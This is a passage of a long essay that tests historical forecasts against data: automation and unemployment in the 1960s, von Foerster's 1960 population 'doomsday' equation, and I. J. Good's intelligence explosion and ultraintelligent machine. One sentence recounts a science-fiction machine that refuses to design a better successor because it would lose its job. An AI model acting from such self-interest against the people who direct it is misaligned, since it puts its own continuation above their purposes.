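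He also came closer than the earlier writers to describing a feedback loop. He thought computers were cheap largely because automated methods produced them. Science increasingly depended on computers, and better computers depended on research in almost every science. He saw no way to know where the process would stop. But he never claimed that each round would go faster than the last, and his argument for mass unemployment did not depend on such acceleration.

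In *Cybernation*, the magazine Dissent took the pamphlet as a sign that the question would soon be whether industrial workers had any hours of work at all. Mattick (1962), a Marxist critic of the American economy, noted that the work force had kept growing while machines continuously displaced labour. Michael answered this kind of objection by saying that automation might differ so much in degree from earlier machines that it became different in kind, which only later figures could settle.

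### The Triple Revolution

The boldest forecast about production came from the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), a group of activists and scholars that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal. In a memorandum sent to President Johnson that March, the committee declared that changes in weapons, civil rights and production were transforming the United States. It argued that cybernation had produced "a system of almost unlimited productive capacity which requires progressively less human labor".

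As evidence, the committee noted that output per hour had risen by more than 3.5 percent a year from 1961 to 1963, above the earlier trend, and it expected faster growth to come. A durable machine might already cost only a third of the yearly wage of the worker it replaced. Unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5 percent, and the committee thought over 8 million people actually wanted work, twice the official count. Of the 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962, it attributed only about 200,000 to private industry's own efforts, and it expected no significant private job creation in the years ahead.

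The committee wanted more machines, together with a right to an adequate income for everyone, whether or not they worked. It reasoned that wages give people the money to buy what industry makes, so an industry that stops paying wages loses its customers and leaves its capacity idle.

### The commission's reply

Congress was worried enough to set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress in August 1964. Its members included Reuther, the economist Robert Solow and Thomas Watson of IBM, who took no part in recommendations about computers because his company sold them. Its report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), rejected the idea that a glut of production was about to make jobs obsolete. The commission found that the pace of change had increased and might increase further, but it saw no "sharp break" and expected none in the next ten years.

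Output per hour in the private economy grew by 2 percent a year from 1909 to 1947 and by 3.2 percent from 1947 to 1965. Reuther and four other commission members pointed out that growth had accelerated by more than half and complained that the report lacked urgency. But the earlier period included the Depression, and much of the later gain came from farms, where productivity rose fastest, by 5.7 percent a year. The commission attributed the rise on farms to cotton pickers, harvesters, fertilisers and insecticides. Without agriculture, the growth rate rose only from 2 to 2.5 percent. In manufacturing, where the committee's cybernation should have appeared first, it was 2.6 percent. The committee's figure of 3.5 percent came from the three years after a recession, when output per hour usually rises quickly.

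Frank Lynn's study of twenty major innovations for the commission provided better evidence of acceleration. Lynn found that the average time from a basic discovery to a product on sale had fallen from 37 years before 1920 to 24 years between the wars and 14 after 1945. But twenty cases is a small sample, and when Edwin Mansfield studied how twelve innovations spread through four industries, he found only a slight and unclear tendency for them to spread faster. The commission concluded that almost any invention that would matter to the economy by 1976 must already be visible.

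The commission explained unemployment with simple arithmetic. If output per hour rises by 2.8 percent a year, the labour force grows by 1.9 percent and yearly hours fall by about 0.4 percent, output must grow by about 4.3 percent a year to keep unemployment from rising. Between 1953 and 1960 it grew by only 2.4 percent a year. The labour force was growing more slowly then, and the commission calculated that another 0.4 points of growth a year would have kept unemployment from rising. It blamed weak demand. The tax cut of 1964 tested this explanation, and unemployment fell from 5.4 percent to about 4 percent while productivity kept rising.

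The pattern of the fall in unemployment also counted against the committee, which had argued that machines were surpassing the abilities of less educated workers. In 1965 the unemployment rate of people with eight years of school or less fell from 7.6 to 5.9 percent, while that of college graduates barely moved. The commission pictured workers in a queue ordered by education, with employers hiring from the front and going further back as total demand rises.

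Spending on the Vietnam War was also rising, so the test was not a clean one. The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution had already argued that unemployment would be several times higher without military and space budgets, then a tenth of national output. That claim is easier to judge now that American defence spending is about 3 percent of output. Unemployment in 2025 was a little over 4 percent.

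### Jobs and productivity since

The commission published employment projections for 1975, so its forecasts are unusually easy to check. It expected 75.9 million non-farm wage and salary jobs, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 77 million. It expected 14.75 million government jobs, and there were 14.7 million. Manufacturing had 18.3 million jobs instead of the projected 19.7 million. The commission had assumed 3 percent unemployment, but the rate averaged 8.5 percent in 1975, partly because the labour force grew more than the commission expected.

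The committee's forecast that private job creation was ending proved completely wrong. Private employers had about 49 million people on their payrolls in 1964 and about 135 million in 2025. The committee was partly right that people were leaving the labour force, since the share of American men aged 25 to 54 who had or sought a job fell from about 97 percent in 1964 to roughly 89 percent now. But so many women entered paid work over the same decades that the labour force grew as a share of the population.

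Factory employment did eventually shrink. By today's definitions, American manufacturing employment rose from about 16 million in 1964 to a peak of 19.6 million in 1979, then fell to about 12.7 million in 2025. Its share of non-farm jobs fell from about 27 percent in 1964 to 8 percent in 2025. The essay *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* quotes a history in which the number of industrial workers began to decline in the 1960s, with more than a million losing their jobs to automation in the first wave. Workers certainly lost jobs, but the total number of manufacturing jobs kept rising for another decade, while manufacturing's share of employment fell.

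Productivity is the more important measure of a runaway, and its growth slowed instead of accelerating. On the bureau's current figures, output per hour in non-farm business grew by about 2.8 percent a year from 1947 to 1973, then by about 1.5 percent until 1995. Growth returned to nearly 3 percent for a decade as companies learned to use computers and networks, fell back to about 1.5 percent before the pandemic, and has been close to 2 percent since 2019. At the committee's rate of 3.5 percent, output per hour would have grown almost eightfold in sixty years, but it has roughly tripled.

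The commission did not foresee the slowdown either, since it expected the post-war rate to continue. Solow, its economist, remarked in 1987, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics."

### What kept people in the factory

In 1952, engineers at MIT demonstrated a numerically controlled milling machine, which followed instructions on punched tape and was very close to what Leaver, Brown and Wiener had described. Yet in the late 1970s only about 2 percent of American machine tools were numerically controlled, and computer control became normal for new tools only in the following decades.

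Set-up time was one reason industry did not come to run itself. Suppose that writing the program and building the clamps for a new part takes ten hours, and that the automatic machine then saves three minutes on each part. A factory must make 200 parts just to recover the set-up time, without counting the price of the machine. Much engineering work is done in smaller batches. The A. O. Smith machine could be so automatic because American carmakers wanted millions of similar frames.

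Managers had motives besides cost. *Forces of Production* (Noble, 2011), a history of automated machine tools, treats their design as a social choice. Engineers could have recorded a skilled machinist's movements and played them back, which would have left the machinist in charge of the program. Companies and the Air Force preferred programs written in an office. Companies still needed someone beside the machine, because tools wear, castings vary, programs contain mistakes, and a crash could wreck an expensive part.

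Even South Korea, the most automated country, had about ten manufacturing workers for each industrial robot in 2023. The International Federation of Robotics counted 1,012 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers there, compared with 295 in the United States and 162 worldwide. Manufacturing still provides about 15 percent of South Korean jobs, nearly twice the American share. Robots alone can't explain the decline in American manufacturing employment, to which imports also contributed. The federation's 2025 report put the world's stock at about 4.7 million robots. It counted 542,000 installations in 2024, more than twice as many as ten years earlier, but annual installations had been roughly flat since 2021.

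A few plants run "lights-out", with nobody on the floor. There are no official statistics on them, so the evidence comes from individual companies. The most relevant example of a possible runaway is FANUC, a Japanese firm whose robots have built other robots since 2001, for up to thirty days at a time without supervision. The robots repeat a design that people drew up, using parts from ordinary suppliers, and the number they build depends on customer orders, so the process does not accelerate itself. FANUC still employs thousands of people to design, sell and repair them. In 2024 the Chinese company Xiaomi opened a phone factory that, it says, runs its key processes around the clock without production workers, though engineers still look after the equipment.

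The car assembly line, Wiener's own example, has been harder to automate fully. Robots weld and paint car bodies, but people still fit much of the wiring, seats and trim, because soft or awkward parts lie slightly differently each time. Tesla tried to automate more of this work and missed its production targets. In 2018 its chief executive, Elon Musk, admitted that "excessive automation" had been a mistake.

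Demand explains why jobs survived even where automation worked. An industry sheds workers if its productivity grows faster than its sales. The commission showed this with farming, where output rose by only 1.4 percent a year between 1947 and 1964 and the number of farmers and farm workers fell from 8.2 million to 4.8 million. But people who spend less on food and goods spend more on other things, and most of the new jobs were in health, education, shops, offices and government.

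The same shift limits how much growth automation can produce. If every American factory had begun running without workers in 1964, and all the displaced workers had found other jobs of average value, non-farm output would have risen once, by about 27 percent, because manufacturing employed 27 percent of non-farm workers. Ordinary growth of 3.5 percent a year produces the same increase in seven years. In 2025 the gain would be only about 8 percent. Each advance in factory automation reduces how much the next can add to the whole economy, unless the machines can also do the jobs people have moved to.

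### The marks

The forecasts by Leaver, Brown and Diebold held up well because they were the most modest. Computer-controlled production exists and works much as the three described, and they gave no date for its arrival. The other four forecasts need to be judged separately.

| Mark | Wiener, 1949 | Simon, 1960 | Michael, 1962 | Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
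| Capability | Partial: a few factories run unattended | Partial: machines do much human work, not all of it | Partial: computers now do much middle-level thinking | Miss: capacity is far from unlimited |
| Date | Miss: 1959–1969 | Miss: 1980 | Miss: about 1982 | Miss: productivity growth soon slowed |
| Mechanism | Hit: sensors, cheap computers and programs | Partial: today's AI learns from data more than from rules modelled on human reasoning | Partial: redesign mattered as much as computers | Partial: machines replaced labour, but mostly one task at a time |
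| Loop | None claimed | None claimed | Partial: computers do help to make better computers | Miss: no lasting acceleration |
| Consequences | Miss: US unemployment was 3.5 percent in 1969 | Partial: personal services grew, but so did desk work | Partial: unions weakened, but middle managers multiplied | Miss: private jobs nearly tripled |

Wiener judged his own predictions more generously. In the 1961 preface to the second edition of *Cybernetics*, he wrote that his automata had "come into their own", and in his last book he called unemployment from automation "no longer conjectural". He was writing just before the expansion that brought unemployment down. Later writers' verdicts depend on which prediction they consider. io9's *The Lost 1949 Essay That Predicted The Computerized World We Live In* finds "uncanny accuracy" in a newspaper article he drafted in the same year as the letter, while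 Bailey, in *Were the Luddites right?*, observes that the mass unemployment never came.

A commenter on *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* offers a different defence, that Wiener was wrong about the speed of progress but right about the economics. If a machine can do whatever a person of average intelligence can do, for less than the minimum wage, a great many people will be out of work. Simon's argument leaves out this case, in which machine time is no longer scarce. No such machine existed in 1969 or 1982, so sixty years of healthy employment figures don't refute the claim, though they do count against forecasters who thought the computers of their own day were already enough to cause mass unemployment.

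## Why did the 1960 equation that put infinite growth in November 2026 fail?

Most of the automation forecasters never wrote down how fast they expected change to speed up, but three electrical engineering researchers at the University of Illinois did so for the world's population. In *Doomsday*, a paper in Science, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted one formula to about two thousand years of population estimates. The formula reaches infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, but the United Nations puts the population that year at about 8.3 billion, growing by less than 1 percent a year.

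### Coalitions against nature

Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows population growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so each fly leaves fewer surviving offspring as the bottle fills, and the population levels off. Von Foerster and colleagues thought this model was wrong for people, who can communicate and form coalitions. At the extreme, the whole population acts like a single player in a game against nature. A bigger coalition is more versatile, so extra people may improve living conditions.

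The paper uses the word "productivity" for births minus deaths per person, which has nothing to do with output per hour. It assumes that this rate, a, rises with the population N:

a = a₀·N^(1/k)

The physicist Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, separates this feedback loop into two links. Let F stand for everything a civilisation has accumulated that helps people to survive, such as knowledge, technology and infrastructure. In suitable units, his equations are:

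dN/dt = F·N and dF/dt = F·N

In the first equation, better technology makes the population grow faster, and in the second, a larger population makes technology improve faster. N and F gain the same amount each year, so once both are large they are nearly equal, and the population grows at a rate proportional to N².

The second link has some independent support. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer pointed out that rising seas at the end of the last ice age had cut several populations off from one another. By about 1500 Eurasia had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, which is also their order by size. The people of tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania, had died out. This ranking is what the loop predicts, but it covers only five cases, and large land masses also have more kinds of crops and animals, which could also explain it.

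### From the assumption to a date

The growth of the whole population is the rate per person multiplied by N:

dN/dt = a₀·N^(1 + 1/k)

This is the growth law dx/dt = c·x^p with p = 1 + 1/k, so any positive k gives a blow-up. Moving N to one side and integrating gives

k·N^(−1/k) = a₀·(t₀ − t)

where t₀ is the constant of integration. Solving for N gives

N = K/(t₀ − t)^k, with K = (k/a₀)^k

The population becomes infinite when t reaches t₀.

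Von Foerster and colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted their equation to them by least squares. The fit gave K = 1.79 × 10¹¹, k = 0.990 and t₀ = 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years. The estimates typically differ from the curve by about 7 percent. With this k, the exponent p is 2.01, and each doubling takes about half the time left before t₀.

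Two numbers that the paper derives from the fit are wrong. It gives the doubling time as 0.445 of the time left, but its own formula gives 0.503. It also gives a₀ as 5.5 × 10⁻¹², which is k/K, but the correct formula, k/K^(1/k), gives 4.3 × 10⁻¹². The online demonstration *End of the world in 2026?* repeats the higher value. Neither error affects the date or the predicted populations, which depend only on K, k and t₀.

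### How serious were they?

The exact day, 13 November 2026, was a joke, as von Foerster was born on 13 November 1911. The equation's date of 2026.87 does fall on about 13 November, but a margin of five and a half years makes the day meaningless. Von Foerster and his co-authors also ran the formula backwards for fun and found that "Adam", the point where N = 1, lived 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began. Time reported in 1960 that von Foerster "does not really believe" people would multiply to infinity, and that he was using the equation to argue for birth control.

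According to Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End*, the demographer Ansley Coale wrote to Science in 1961 that most of his colleagues took the paper for a joke and that its theory did not hold up under scrutiny. The authors replied that birth and death rates are enough to predict the number of fruit flies but not the number of humans, and suggested that Coale ask a physicist to help him with the equations.

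Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot meant the mechanism seriously. They argued that technology had kept pace with population for over a hundred generations and would do so for at least three more, so their great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". They expected growth to keep accelerating unless society built a control mechanism, or "peoplo-stat". This would have to halve the birth rate and reduce the average family to just over two children, perhaps through heavy taxes on larger families. They thought this would be extraordinarily difficult, and harder the longer people waited.

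### Ahead of schedule until the 1990s

The table compares the formula's value on 1 January of each year with the UN's current mid-year figures, in billions.

| Year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.1 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 2026 | 205 | 8.3 |

For three decades, the world's population was larger than the equation predicted. Umpleby, in *Papers on World Population*, lists letters to Science about the prediction's accuracy, including James Serrin's "Is 'Doomsday' on Target?" from 1975 and Stuart Umpleby's "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" from 1987. The demographer Keyfitz (1977), in *Population of the World and Its Regions, 1975-2050*, noted that the world was just passing 4 billion people, when the formula gave 3.7 billion. The mathematician Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November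 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that the population was still ahead of the prediction in 1994, halfway between the paper's publication and its doomsday date. However, data up to 2010 no longer fitted the model.

Umpleby's title was correct, but the forecast was already failing when he wrote it. In 1987 the formula required annual population growth of 2.5 percent, and actual growth was about 1.8 percent. Johansen and Sornette dated the growth rate's peak to 1970, but the UN's current figures place it in the mid-1960s, at a little over 2 percent. The population stayed ahead of the formula for thirty years after that because it had started above the curve and had grown faster than the formula required in the 1960s. The break therefore appeared in the population's size about a generation later than in its growth rate.

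The formula was also bound to fail before 2026, whatever people chose to do. The highest national birth rates on record are between 5 and 6 births a year for every 100 people. By about 2010, the formula required the world's population to grow faster than those birth rates would allow even if nobody died.

### One curve or several?

Von Foerster and colleagues claimed that their curve had held for two millennia. As evidence, they calculated that Charlemagne could have used it to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Yakovenko tested the claim on a longer series, from 10,000 BCE to 2023, by plotting 1/N against time, where N is world population. A hyperbola with exponent k = 1 would appear as a straight line that reaches zero at the singularity. He found that population growth had followed different patterns in different periods rather than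 a single curve throughout.

| Period | Pattern in Yakovenko's fit | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–3000 BCE | Exponential, growing 2.7-fold every 2,800 years | No singularity |
| 3000 BCE–1700 | Increasingly faster than exponential | Singularity in 3130 |
| 1700–2000 | Hyperbolic | Singularity in 2030 |
| Since 2000 | Slowing | Peak of 8.23 billion in 2030 |

Yakovenko's hyperbola puts infinite growth within four years of the date predicted in 1960, but it fits only the three centuries after 1700. By his fit, a forecast made under Elizabeth I would have given 3130, about eleven hundred years later. Around 1693, the yearly population increase for a given population size roughly quadrupled, which Yakovenko attributes to the start of the Industrial Revolution and the burning of fossil fuels. He supports this by showing that carbon dioxide in the air rose in proportion to population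 from 1700 to 2000. The correlation is striking, but most things connected with industry rose over those centuries. The early population figures are also largely guesswork, so the exact boundaries between his growth regimes deserve little weight.

The date when the hyperbola ended depends on the measure. Yakovenko puts it at about 2000, when the size of the population left his line. Bradshaw (2026), an ecologist who studied two centuries of records with Paul Ehrlich and others, describes an earlier phase in which growth sped up as the population rose and a later phase in which it slowed. Flinders University's *Global human population pushing Earth past breaking point* (2026) reports that growth sped up only before the 1950s. These dates are compatible because a growth rate can stop rising decades before the total visibly falls below the hyperbola.

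Yakovenko's forecast already looks doubtful. In February 2026 his project page, *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions*, still gave 2030 as the year population would peak. The UN's population figure for 2026 is already above his predicted maximum, although he used World Bank figures, which run slightly lower. The growth rate is a fairer test, and his formula gives about 0.4 percent for 2026, half the UN's estimate. The UN's 2024 report puts the peak in the mid-2080s, and Bradshaw's model puts it between 2067 and 2076, at 11.7 to 12.4 billion people.

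### Why more output stopped producing more people

For most of history, a better harvest meant more children survived, and some of those children found ways to improve the harvest. Since 1960, world output per person has roughly tripled and food production has outpaced population. But births fell from about five per woman in the 1960s to a little over two today, so rising output no longer led to more people.

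Demographers give several reasons why birth rates fell, and still dispute their relative importance. When fewer children die, parents need fewer births to have the family they want. Schooling makes each child more expensive, and a mother who could do paid work loses wages by staying at home. Contraception lets couples act on these considerations. Income can't be the only cause, because birth rates also fell steeply in countries that were still poor, such as Bangladesh. But richer people generally had fewer children, the reverse of what the equation assumed.

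Yakovenko argues instead that the characteristic time of growth, which keeps shrinking in a hyperbola, can't shrink much below the length of a human life. The shortest growth time in his fit is 64 years. His argument explains why the acceleration had to end, but not why families became smaller. A population growing as fast as biology allows could have kept growing exponentially at several percent a year.

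So the peoplo-stat was largely unnecessary. The average family shrank almost to the size the paper recommended, mostly because couples chose to have fewer children. China imposed a one-child limit, but only in about 1980, after the world's growth rate had peaked.

### Could machines restore the link?

In April 2019 the American blogger Scott Alexander published "1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled". He called the post "very speculative" and credited the AI researcher Paul Christiano with most of the good ideas (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2019). Alexander argues that economic growth had been hyperbolic because wealth produced people and people produced ideas. When wealth stopped producing people, growth became merely exponential. If machines could do research, wealth could produce researchers without more births, and the old acceleration might resume.

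The obvious objection is that ideas are getting harder to find, as Bloom and colleagues concluded. A simple model shows why that may not be enough. Let M be the number of machine researchers and A the level of technology:

dM/dt = A·M and dA/dt = A^(1−β)·M

A larger β means that ideas become harder to find as technology advances. Dividing the first equation by the second gives dM/dA = A^β, so M approaches A^(β+1)/(β+1). Substituting this into the second equation gives dA/dt = A²/(β+1), which is hyperbolic for any β above zero. With β = 3, discovery gets much harder, but the explosion in this model still happens at a quarter of the speed, because the supply of researchers grows fast enough to make up for the difficulty.

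The result depends on the first equation, in which better technology lets machines multiply ever faster. If factories, power stations and mines limit the growth of M to a fixed percentage a year, the same model gives only exponential growth in technology. Construction times may limit the growth of machines in this way, as biology limited the growth of the human population. The model also requires machines to do everything researchers do, including running experiments and building the next machines. If AI systems do only part of this work, progress is still limited by how fast people can do the rest.

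Growth driven by machine researchers would also depend on their owners continuing to reinvest. The human loop broke because people with more wealth chose to spend it on something other than larger families, not because food ran out. The owners of machine researchers could likewise prefer dividends, or governments could limit how many they run. Competition might make it harder for firms to hold back than it was for parents, who lost little by having two children when the neighbours had five.

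Alexander's argument also assumes that one continuous feedback loop drove the earlier acceleration. If Yakovenko is right about the jump around 1700, coal and industry may have moved the world from a slow growth path to a faster one, and the smooth curve through both would be partly a coincidence. Machines would then have less of an old trend to restore, although they could still start a new one.

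### The marks

Taken literally, the 1960 paper only describes what would happen if the population kept growing as it had before. Its testable claim is that growth would keep accelerating unless society deliberately controlled it.

| Mark | Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960 |
|---|---|
| Capability | Partial: technology has fed 8.3 billion people, but nothing could support unlimited numbers |
| Date | Miss: the population fell behind the curve in the mid-1990s |
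| Mechanism | Partial: cooperation and technology did support more people, but prosperity reduced births |
| Loop | Miss: it fits the centuries before 1960, but the growth rate peaked within about a decade of the forecast |
| Consequences | Miss: nobody is being squeezed to death, and families shrank without a peoplo-stat |

Alexander's argument names no date, and the machines it requires do not yet exist, so its marks remain open.

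## How have the date and the mechanism of Good's ultraintelligent machine fared?

Alexander's idea of machine researchers was already old in 2019. Sixty years earlier, I. J. Good had described machines that design better machines. Good broke German codes alongside Alan Turing during the Second World War and later became a professor of statistics. According to *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), the mathematician John von Neumann came close to the same idea in 1949, when he said that automata above a "critical size" could produce others more complex than themselves. Good went further by giving dates and describing the machine in detail, including its pulse rate.

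### Four dates

In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5. This assumed that somebody would build one within a hundred years, which he thought more likely than not. He thought a good enough machine, costing perhaps $100 million, could design a better one and set off an "explosion".

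In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good offered 1978 as the date for the machine, "for what it is worth". In his best-known statement, from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he called it "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. He still expected it within a few decades when he wrote *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970). Muehlhauser's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016) quotes that paper's date as "c. 1994 ± 10".

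| Year | What Good expected | When | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | 1979 (1972 to 1989) | 20 |
| 1962 | Machines that design their successors and transform science | 1978 | 16 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, with a better than even chance | By the end of 2000 | Up to 35 |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1994 (1984 to 2004) | 24 |

Good's best guess for the date moved from 1979 in 1959 to 1978 in 1962, and then to 1994 in 1970. Between 1962 and 1970, the predicted date moved back two years for every year that passed. His 1965 statement that the machine had a better than even chance of arriving by 2000 is compatible with a best guess of 1978, and he finished the first draft of that paper in April 1963, only a year after he published that guess, so the statement was not a step in the move from 1978 to 1994.

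All of these dates have passed. The 1959 forecast has held up best, since the AI systems of the 2020s are arguably really useful artificial brains, but they took more than sixty years, about twice Good's upper limit. The 1970 forecast looks worst. If a statistician's "± 10" means one standard deviation of a normal curve, Good gave less than one chance in a thousand that the machine would still not exist in 2026. The 1965 wording was much safer, because it allowed a probability of failure of just under one half.

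### The explosion, step by step

The famous passage introducing the intelligence explosion in Good's 1965 paper starts with a machine already far more intelligent than any human. His explanation of how engineers would build such a machine comes two paragraphs later and is easy to miss.

The step comes in his reply to B. V. Bowden, a British computer pioneer. Bowden had said on television that nobody needed a machine with the intelligence of a man, because it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of merely ordinary ability would be uneconomical. But he thought it "fairly probable" that, if engineers could build one, they could build an ultraintelligent machine for double the cost. His whole argument then runs as follows:

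1. Engineers can build a machine with the intelligence of a person.
2. For about twice the cost, they can build one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
3. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine can design a better one.
4. The better machine does the same, and progress becomes explosive, which Good defined in 1962 as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science".

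In 1962 Good himself questioned the first premise by considering a possible "ceiling" on machine intelligence. People would then have to make do with machines that retrieved information superbly, translated languages and wrote poetry at great speed, but mostly without inspiration. This describes the chatbots of 2023 fairly well, but fits the systems of 2026 less closely. Good thought there was probably no ceiling. Nobody has found one since, though no system yet matches people at every intellectual task.

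Good's evidence for the second premise was biological. The hard part, he wrote in 1962, was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with that of a human baby would cost many times more, but one with that of a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than the ordinary baby. Newton's brain took no more food to grow than his neighbour's, which suggests that small differences in a brain can matter a great deal, but not that an engineer could find the right differences by spending twice as much.

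Chess offers a rough test. Doubling a computer's speed has usually added 50 to 70 Elo points to a chess program's rating, and a player rated 60 points above an opponent scores about 59 percent against them. Spending twice as much on a program level with the human champion would therefore make it slightly better than the champion. The best programs are now about 750 points above the champion, a lead that would take about twelve doublings to build from speed alone. Language models show a similar pattern. OpenAI researchers found in 2020 that each doubling of the computing used in training reduced a model's prediction error by only about 3 percent.

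In Good's defence, programmers achieved much of the gain in chess with better software, without spending more on hardware. His argument also holds at a higher price. Suppose that ultraintelligence costs a thousand times as much as human-level intelligence, and that the price of computing halves every eighteen months. After ten halvings, or fifteen years, ultraintelligence would cost about what human-level intelligence cost at the start. The doubling step therefore affects how long people would have to adapt much more than it affects whether the later steps follow.

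The third premise compares the machine with "any man however clever", but designing a computer takes thousands of specialists and very expensive factories and instruments. A machine could surpass each of those specialists and still fall well short of the industry as a whole. Good partly answered this objection in 1962, when he pointed out that machines could communicate fast enough to act as one, whereas human committees have to talk. Copying strengthens his answer, because once engineers have trained one network, they can run as many copies as they have chips for. The premise requires a large population of machines, so whether it holds depends partly on money.

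Good also discussed a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it would lose its job. He suggested that the machine could instead improve itself by acquiring new equipment.

The fourth premise is the weakest. The philosopher David Chalmers pointed out in 2010 that the argument needs a proportionality thesis, meaning that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligence. Suppose a machine rated 100 designs one rated 120. If each later gain is half the one before, the ratings go 130, 135, 137.5 and never reach 140. If each machine improves on its designer by 20 percent, the rating passes 600 after ten generations. Good gave no reason to expect the second pattern. According to an editor's note in his 1962 chapter, some problems might remain unsolved for a long time even with a very good artificial intelligence, though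 its example was psychical research rather than machine design.

Even in the first pattern, machines could become much more intelligent than people if 140 is far enough above the best human, but there would be no runaway. AI systems already do part of the work of building their successors, though people still direct that work, so nobody has yet seen what happens when an ultraintelligent machine directs it.

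One of Good's claims about pace has failed. In 1959 he thought that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near a critical size, so the world would go very quickly from having no good machines to having a great many excellent ones. But neural networks were reading bank cheques in the 1990s and translating web pages in the 2010s, long before anyone could hold a conversation with one. Good had hoped for a slower transition like this, and recommended simulating intelligence on ordinary computers because it would give people more time to adapt.

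### The machine he described

Good did not claim to have a blueprint, and he hedged most of his technical guesses. Taken together they are still remarkably good.

| Good's forecast | How it compares with systems of 2025 and 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A vast artificial neural network | All the leading systems are neural networks, and some have a trillion adjustable weights | Hit |
| Millions of units working in parallel, perhaps linked by tiny radios | Tens of thousands of chips work together, each with thousands of arithmetic units, but wires and optical fibres link them | Hit, except for the radios |
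| Learning partly by positive and negative reinforcement | Reinforcement follows a much longer training on text | Hit |
| Great facility with language | Language is the main way of training and instructing them | Hit |
| A large electronic computer and information store alongside | The network can run ordinary programs and search databases, but it also runs on digital computers itself | Partial |
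| One billion pulses per second by 1980 | Today's AI chips run at about two billion, but computers reached one billion only around 2000 | Miss on date |
| Close teams of people and machines first | Programmers and scientists now work this way | Hit |

Good's bet on neural networks looks better because he was not simply following a fashion. In his 1959 report on the perceptron, an early network by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, Good counted choosing a good name and getting a lot of publicity among Rosenblatt's main contributions. In 1969 a book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple networks had severe limits, and money for research on them soon dried up, according to a history that Muehlhauser quotes. Good turned out to be right more than forty years later. In a 1996 interview he remembered his view as more cautious than the 1965 paper suggests. Barrat quotes him in *Why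 a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* as saying he had thought networks "as likely as programming" to produce an intelligent machine.

His treatment of language was better still. Good thought a network could learn meaning much as a child does, without anyone first solving the problems of semantics, while most researchers who wanted computers to understand sentences expected to write down rules of grammar and meaning. He noticed that people see "ferry" and "fare" as related in the same way as "bus" and "fare", even if they have never heard the first pair together. Counting pairs of words can't explain this, but a machine could work it out by noticing that "ferry" and "bus" appear with similar words. He also proposed giving every index term and document a list of numbers, and comparing the lists to measure how relevant one was to the other. He remarked that this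 would take an exceedingly large amount of calculation. Modern language models also represent words as lists of numbers, which they learn from huge amounts of text.

Good was less accurate about how the machine would be taught. He imagined an instructor who would teach it by demonstration, reward and punishment, and later by conversation. He estimated that a person can't learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion fragments of words. At fifteen fragments to a statement, that is about a trillion statements, or 100,000 human lifetimes by Good's estimate. Most of this training consists of predicting the next fragment. Reinforcement comes afterwards, from people who rate the answers or from programs that check solutions in mathematics and coding.

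Human-machine teams arrived in the order Good expected. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check the many cases. Good had expected such feats to attract large grants by about 1980, but they did little for neural networks, which remained out of favour.

Good's cost estimates can be compared with real prices, with some care. In 1962 he put the cost at 10^(8.7 ± 1.0) dollars, or about $500 million, with a range of $50 million to $5 billion. In today's money that is roughly $5 billion, with a range of $500 million to $50 billion. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the hardware of Colossus, a cluster of 200,000 AI chips belonging to Elon Musk's company xAI, had cost about $7 billion. Training a single model can cost far less. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million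 to train, and DeepSeek put the final training run of V3 at under $6 million. Good's estimate was therefore close to the price of the largest machines of 2025, although they did not achieve ultraintelligence.

Good badly underestimated how much people would be willing to spend. An economist had valued John Maynard Keynes at £100 billion to the world, and Good used this sum as a unit. He thought an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a "megakeynes", a million times as much, but doubted that anyone would spend more than a "millikeynes" on it, which is £100 million (about $3 billion today). In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced plans to spend $500 billion on data centres within four years.

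### The brain as a blueprint

Most of the 1965 paper is about the brain. Good thought designers would need a theory of how the brain stores memory and meaning, and he adapted one from the psychologist Donald Hebb. In 1949 Hebb proposed that a thought corresponds to a cell assembly, a large group of neurons that keep one another active for a fraction of a second. In Good's version, one assembly dominates the cortex at a time, for about half a second, and often stands for a word or familiar phrase.

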